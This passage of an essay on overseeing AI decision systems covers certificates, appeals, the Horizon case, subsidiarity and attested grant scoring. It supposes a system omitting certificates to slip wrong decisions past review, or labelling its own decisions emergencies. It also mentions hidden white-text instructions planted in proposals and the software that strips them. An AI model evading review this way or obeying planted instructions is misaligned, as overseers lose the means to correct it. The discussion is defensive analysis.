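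The case for letting uncertified decisions stand is that governments couldn't function if every act needed a proof. Courts commonly presume that officials have acted properly until somebody shows otherwise. Extending that presumption to a system could save lives where the system has a much better record than people and delay is dangerous.

But the decision-maker could then avoid review by leaving out the certificate. A system trying to get wrong decisions past the panel would do this, so the number of wrong decisions would probably rise above 100. Appeals would then provide no real review in the cases that most needed it.

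Something similar happened in English criminal courts, which presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office used figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran local branches over money that seemed to be missing. They could rarely get the evidence to challenge the figures. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Hicks argues from this case that systems should keep evidence that the people affected can use in a dispute, and that an audit showing that a system complies with the rules is a poor substitute.

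The best case for returning decisions to people depends more on self-government and accountability than on accuracy. When a decision lacks a certificate because there is no agreed standard, the system's greater ability may not make its answer any better. Rost describes the principle of *subsidiarity*, that authority should rest at the lowest level that can use it effectively. This is partly because communities value governing themselves, even when a higher authority would be more efficient. That reasoning applies well to a budget or a custody case. People who answer to voters can also lose their jobs over a bad decision.

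In practice, people might just sign whatever the system recommends. Judge Smith doubted that any hearing officer in Houston would feel free to disregard a teacher's score, and a superhuman adviser would be harder to disregard. There may also be too many decisions for people to make carefully. And the system would influence which cases people saw, because it would choose where to look for certificates.

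A record of the system's advice would help a little. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for research grants, where an AI system scores proposals and a human panel decides who gets the money. The system runs in a sealed part of a computer's processor, which signs a statement of which model, scoring rules and document it used. An appeal board can check the signature without seeing the scoring rules, which the agency keeps secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants may also hide instructions to the AI system in a proposal, for example in white text, so the software removes these and records that it did so. Bicakci notes that none of this proves that a score is fair or correct. A mathematical proof of the calculation would remove the need to trust the processor's manufacturer, but it would still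 take far too much computing for large language models.

A government can use different rules for different kinds of decision. Punishments without a certificate could be void, and decisions about values could go to people. Emergency measures could stand for two weeks and then end unless people renewed them. That would limit the damage from a bad closure and give parents time to collect evidence and the panel time to hear it. The weak point is the word "emergency", which has the same open texture as "vehicle". A decision-maker that could apply the word to its own decisions could choose which rule applied to them.
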